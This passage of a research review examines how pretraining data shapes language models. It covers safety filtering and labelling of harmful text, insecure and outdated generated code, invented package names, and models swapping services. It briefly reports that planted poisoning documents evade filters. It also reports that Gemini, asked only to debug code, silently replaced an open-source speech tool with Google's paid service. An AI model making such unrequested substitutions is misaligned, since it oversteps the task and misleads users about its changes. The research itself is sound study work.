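In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared removing harmful web pages with several alternatives in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored pages for harm from 0 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote moderately harmful pages to explain their context. For example, it turned a page about a lynching postcard into a conversation between a parent and child about racism. It turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons.

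After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then trained them on school mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with safety. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
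| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers added | about 8% |

Training only on the safest pages made the models slightly less safe than training on unfiltered pages. Maini and colleagues think that a model never trained on harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues later tested variants of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt through further training.

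The warning markers in the last row work somewhat like MeCo's domain names. The researchers inserted a special token at random points in harmful passages, and the model learned to associate it with such text. As the model generates text, software can check how likely the marker is to come next and drop the riskiest continuations. Timing also mattered here, since models that were introduced to the marker only after pretraining still answered about 30% of the harmful requests.

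These results support labelling, but about two-thirds of the improvement over training on the safest pages appeared before the markers were added. That part came from new text that Llama wrote, including thousands of direct demonstrations of refusal. The experiment therefore supports adding explanations and refusals at least as much as keeping harmful pages in their original form.

Li and colleagues also tried two older labelling methods, which attach a toxicity score or a short description to the training text. On ToxiGen, the labels reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On RealToxicityPrompts they made very little difference, with scores of 28.3 and 30.1 compared with 31.2 for the clean model. How well labels work evidently depends on the kind of prompt as well as on the training data.

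The experiments support keeping some hateful text with a label or an explanation, although they used models of less than 2 billion parameters. Commercial developers do not seem to have settled on one approach. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removes sexual content and sensitive personal information from pretraining data. It leaves filters for particular harms to future work, with separate safety training used for the rest. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers who mentioned such filters did not explain precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

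### What filters wrongly remove and what they miss

Filters can also remove harmless writing by the people whom hateful text targets. C4's list of obscene terms, for example, disproportionately removed African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. A filter based on a word list removes text containing a listed word whether the word is used as an insult or as a group's ordinary description of itself.

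Classifiers use more of the context, but they involve a similar trade-off. Maini and colleagues scored each page with two classifiers and used the higher score, to miss as little harmful text as possible. This also flags more harmless text. If a classifier makes more mistakes on one dialect than on others, the model will train on less of that dialect, and its speakers may get worse answers.

Labelling keeps passages that a classifier has wrongly marked as harmful, but the marker may teach the model to treat the dialect itself as a sign of harmful content. Rewriting keeps the subject of a passage but replaces the author's words with another language model's. Developers would need to check each method on writing by the affected groups, because an average error rate can hide a high rate for a small group.

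Filters can also let harmful documents through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that small numbers of deliberately planted documents can affect a model and that standard filters miss some of them. A small share of the tokens therefore doesn't show that a source is harmless.

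## Do popular code sources make models write insecure or outdated code?

Training on public code could lead a model to write poor code in several ways. Popular repositories and answer sites contain flawed examples that a model can learn to imitate. Code for old versions of a library stays online after the library changes, and there may be more of it than code for the new version. A model may also default to a language or tool that suits the task badly, as when the models Twist and colleagues tested wrote trading platforms in Python.

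Most studies of generated code measure only what finished models write, so they don't test whether training data causes insecure output. Some writers assume that it does. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, for example, attributes insecure output to pretraining data because insecure patterns are common in public repositories.

### Insecure code

Training collections contain flawed code. *Cracks in The Stack* compares almost 600 million samples in The Stack v2 with the later history of the same files. Of these samples, 17% have newer versions, and 17% of those newer versions fix a bug, so roughly 3% of the samples contain a bug that someone later fixed. Even the cleaned version of the collection includes code affected by 6,947 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.

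Concern about what models do with such code goes back to a 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues. According to *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), they found security weaknesses in 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, wrote for the study.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task calls for a single function and doesn't mention security. The researchers collected 100 programs per task from each model, checked whether each program worked, and then ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

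Among the newest flagship models, the share of all programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of Gemini's programs worked, about 30% of its working programs were insecure. In every model family, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. Some of that gain may be artificial, because the benchmark is older than most of the models and its tasks may have been in their training data.

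These rates can't be compared with Copilot's 40% because the tasks and tests differ. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used an automatic scanner and GPT-4o as judges, and reports flaws in at least 73% of the snippets that seven older tools wrote for 81 Python prompts. The detection method alone can change a rate a lot. In earlier work that Santos de Moura and colleagues describe, a scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of a set of Copilot samples, while people who read the same samples found it in 74%.

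For 27 of the 32 models, working programs were most often insecure when written in C. On average, Go and C++ came next, followed by JavaScript and Python. This complicates the criticism of Python as a default. If a model wrote a trading platform in C++, the language it recommends, the program would probably be faster but possibly less secure. The benchmark does not cover Rust.

Some differences between languages probably come more from their libraries than from the number of bad examples online. When the task was to check the signature on an access token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm, and the insecure programs in other languages omitted that step. When the task was to load YAML, a format often used for settings files, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure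 and none of the JavaScript ones were. JavaScript's loader is safe by default, whereas the benchmark's prompt imports an unsafe Python loader, which most of the Python programs used.

Other weaknesses are harder to explain this way. Nearly every model wrote outside input to a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Models trained separately by different companies are unlikely to share this omission by chance, so shared training documents are a plausible cause. But Santos de Moura and colleagues did not examine any training data, and the models could share the omission because ordinary tests never penalise it.

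*Broken by Default* (2026) makes a similar inference about C programs that request memory. Most C code online doesn't check these requests for numerical overflow, and models also omit the check. Asking for secure code improved the results by only four percentage points on average and had no measurable effect on the memory tasks. In a separate test, models that reviewed generated code detected the problem in 70 of 89 cases, so they often recognised a flaw that they did not avoid when writing. The flaw's persistence is consistent with models having learned it from flawed examples, but does not establish that they did.

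*Taught by the Flawed* (2025) tested whether flawed training code makes models write insecure code. The researchers removed flawed functions from a Python collection, using a program that inspects code without running it. They then trained one model on the filtered collection and another on the full one. The model trained on the filtered collection wrote code with fewer security issues and produced correct solutions at about the same rate.

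This is good evidence that flawed examples contribute to insecure output. It would be stronger with a third model trained on a random sample the same size as the filtered set, because filtering also shrinks the data and changes its mix of programs. The experiment does not show how much of the insecurity in commercial models comes from flawed examples, or whether repositories or answer sites contribute more.

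### Outdated functions

Developers who deprecate a library function advise programmers to stop using it and usually name a replacement. For *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) took 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements, and collected 28,125 pieces of public Python code that used one or the other. They cut each piece just before the call and had seven models, the largest of them GPT-3.5, write the next line. When a model used one of the two functions, it was the deprecated one in 25% to 38% of cases, depending on the model.

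The surrounding code mattered far more than the choice of model. The models chose the old function 70% to 90% of the time in code that originally used it, but only 9% to 18% of the time in code that originally used the new one. The overall rates therefore depend on the mix of prompts, about a third of which came from outdated code. With equal numbers of prompts from both kinds of code, CodeLlama would have chosen the old function about 47% of the time instead of 34%.

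Wang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to training data. They could not inspect the data behind models such as GPT-3.5, so they searched public repositories instead. Deprecated calls were common in the results but did not outnumber their replacements, appearing in 9,022 functions compared with 19,103. For each library, these counts can also be roughly compared with the models' behaviour.

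| Library | Deprecated share of the public code found | Deprecated share of models' relevant completions |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 14% | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 16% | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 24% | under 25% |
| seaborn | 40% | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 42% | 50–70% |
| scikit-learn | 45% | under 20% |
| pandas | 50% | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 61% | 40–100% |

Scikit-learn had one of the lower rates of deprecated calls and SciPy one of the higher, the reverse of what frequency alone would predict. Wang and colleagues suggest that models confuse old and new functions most when the surrounding code looks the same. PyTorch, for example, moved a function from `torch.lstsq` to `torch.linalg.lstsq` without changing how programmers use it, so the preceding lines give few clues to the version. That fits the idea that a model infers what kind of document it is continuing. The counts for pandas and Transformers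 are too small to conclude much from.

A model can also write outdated code because the new function did not exist when its training data ended. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 270 changes to Python libraries made after December 2023, and 11 models whose training data ended earlier. Every prompt described the change, and some prompts also included the current documentation.

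| What the prompt contained | Code that attempted to follow the change | Share of those attempts that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

Multiplying the two averages in each row suggests that the documentation roughly doubled the success rate, from about 32% to 62%. Telling the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share of runnable attempts to about 74%. When a model still did not follow the change, it used the old function in only 16.4% of cases and more often left out what the change required.

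Ashik and colleagues chose all 11 models because they are old. Web access does not guarantee success. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark of code for specific library versions, describes a coding assistant that failed to solve a problem even though it could search for the correct function.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) proposes removing deprecated usage from the model, because correcting a call as the model generates code leaves its weights unchanged. A more direct test of whether the training data causes outdated code would be to train two models on the same programs, replacing the old calls with new ones in one model's copy.

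### Package names that do not exist

Models sometimes tell users to install a package that nobody has published. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave each of five models about 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions and checked every package name against the public registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were of invented packages, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response, mainly because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

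An earlier study of 2024 models found average rates of 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap has apparently closed.

Someone could publish a malicious package under a name the model invented, and a user who trusted the model would install it. Few people seem to have registered these names so far. About 1% were registered within six months, and names that Churilov had accidentally made public were no more likely to be registered than the others. But at least 23 of the names had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed.

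All five models invented the same 104 package names. Shared training documents could explain this, but so could common naming conventions that lead different models to the same plausible guess. Correct code may also lead a model to the wrong package name, because the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package to install. For example, Python programs import `cv2`, but the package is called `opencv-python`.

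The models invented names about twice as often for questions written by a language model as for questions from Stack Overflow. They may have trained on the Stack Overflow questions and answers, which would make those questions easier. Churilov did not have the training data to check this.

### Code changed to use another provider

A default can also favour a company. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, wrote 17,014 prompts for 30 kinds of task that usually need an outside service or library, such as speech recognition or cloud hosting. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For prompts without existing code, they measured how unevenly the models used different providers with the Gini index:

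G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of providers and xᵢ is the number of times a model used provider i, with providers ordered from least to most used. The index is 0 when a model uses all providers equally. If a model uses four providers once each and a fifth provider 96 times, the index is 0.76. The median in the study was 0.80. For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's programs used Google's services.

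The other prompts included working or faulty code that already used a particular service, and asked the model to debug it, translate it into Java, add a function or make a similar change. In 11,582 responses, or 2.0%, the model replaced the service with another provider's. The study began with such a case, in which one of the researchers asked Gemini to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool, and Gemini rewrote it to use Google's paid speech service. In a small user study, 87% of participants did not notice a replacement.

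Not every replacement reflects a preference. Translation into Java was one of the tasks with the most replacements, and some Python services may have no Java version. The providers that models switched to also did not significantly match the ones they chose when writing code from scratch, so the two behaviours may have different causes. In a subset of prompts chosen to include many replacements, telling GPT-4o to keep the named service cut its replacement rate from 26.9% to 7.5%, but asking it to be fair and objective raised the rate to 35.8%.

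Zhang and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they compared the models' choices with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market, and its services appeared in more than 30% of the cloud-hosting programs. Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the market but appeared in only 2% of the programs. This suggests that models don't simply reproduce the market, but training data could still explain the gap, because a service that large companies use in private code can have many customers and few examples in public repositories. Google could also have favoured its own services when training Gemini, either on purpose or by using its own documentation. The researchers could not distinguish between these possibilities.

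### Do the defaults reinforce themselves?

Twist and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which models choose popular tools, new projects adopt them, and later training data contains even more of them. Whether this makes a tool more dominant depends on how strongly models exaggerate its lead. In a simple version,

s′ = (1 − m)h + m f(s)

where s is a tool's share of the code in one training corpus and s′ is its share in the next. Models write a fraction m of the new code and choose the tool with frequency f(s), and people who decide for themselves choose it with frequency h.

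Suppose two tools compete, the leader has 60% of the corpus, people choose it 60% of the time, and models write half of all new code. If models only match their data, the leader stays at 60%. If they sample at a temperature of 0.5, they choose it 69% of the time, and its share of the next corpus is 65%. Over many rounds, the share settles at 75%, because half the code still follows people's own choices. It would climb further if people began to copy the models. (These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that each corpus contains only new code.)

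There is evidence for parts of this feedback loop. Models have strong defaults, and earlier research cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues found that developers merge ChatGPT's code into open-source projects. Evidence for the later steps is missing. Twist and colleagues did not measure whether a tool gained users because models chose it, or whether its share of a later corpus rose as a result. To show this, researchers would need to compare tools that models favour with similar tools that were growing equally fast before coding assistants became common.

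The newest data on coding agents does not show them steadily shifting towards older tools. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeats Ong and Vikati's survey of Claude Code with two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. When setting up a database library in JavaScript projects, Fable chose the newer Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once. Both models also wrote their own code instead of using an existing product in 21.4% and 20.5% of choices, compared with 11% to 13.7% for the three earlier models.

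Caching, which stores recent results for reuse, shows the change most clearly. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, but Fable did in 57% of cases. This shift happened even though Redis, the usual caching product, dates from 2009 and is well established in public code. All 16 caches that Fable wrote itself came with a note naming Redis as a later replacement, so Redis could stay common in future training text even as fewer new projects install it.

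The training data for Fable and Opus 4.8 ends in the same month. On 248 shared prompts, they agreed 95% of the time on whether to use a product at all, but only 80% of the time on the exact choice. Amplifying concludes that training data does not determine which brand a model prefers. That is plausible, but two models with the same cutoff date may have trained on different documents, and random variation between runs would also produce disagreements. Amplifying sells private benchmarks to tool makers, so it has an interest in showing that these preferences can change.

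Common defaults also have benefits. Twist and colleagues note that familiar tools speed up early work and make programs easier to combine. Widely used libraries are also likely to have better documentation and more people looking for faults. A flaw in a popular default spreads to many projects at once, but a safe default, such as JavaScript's YAML loader, spreads just as widely.
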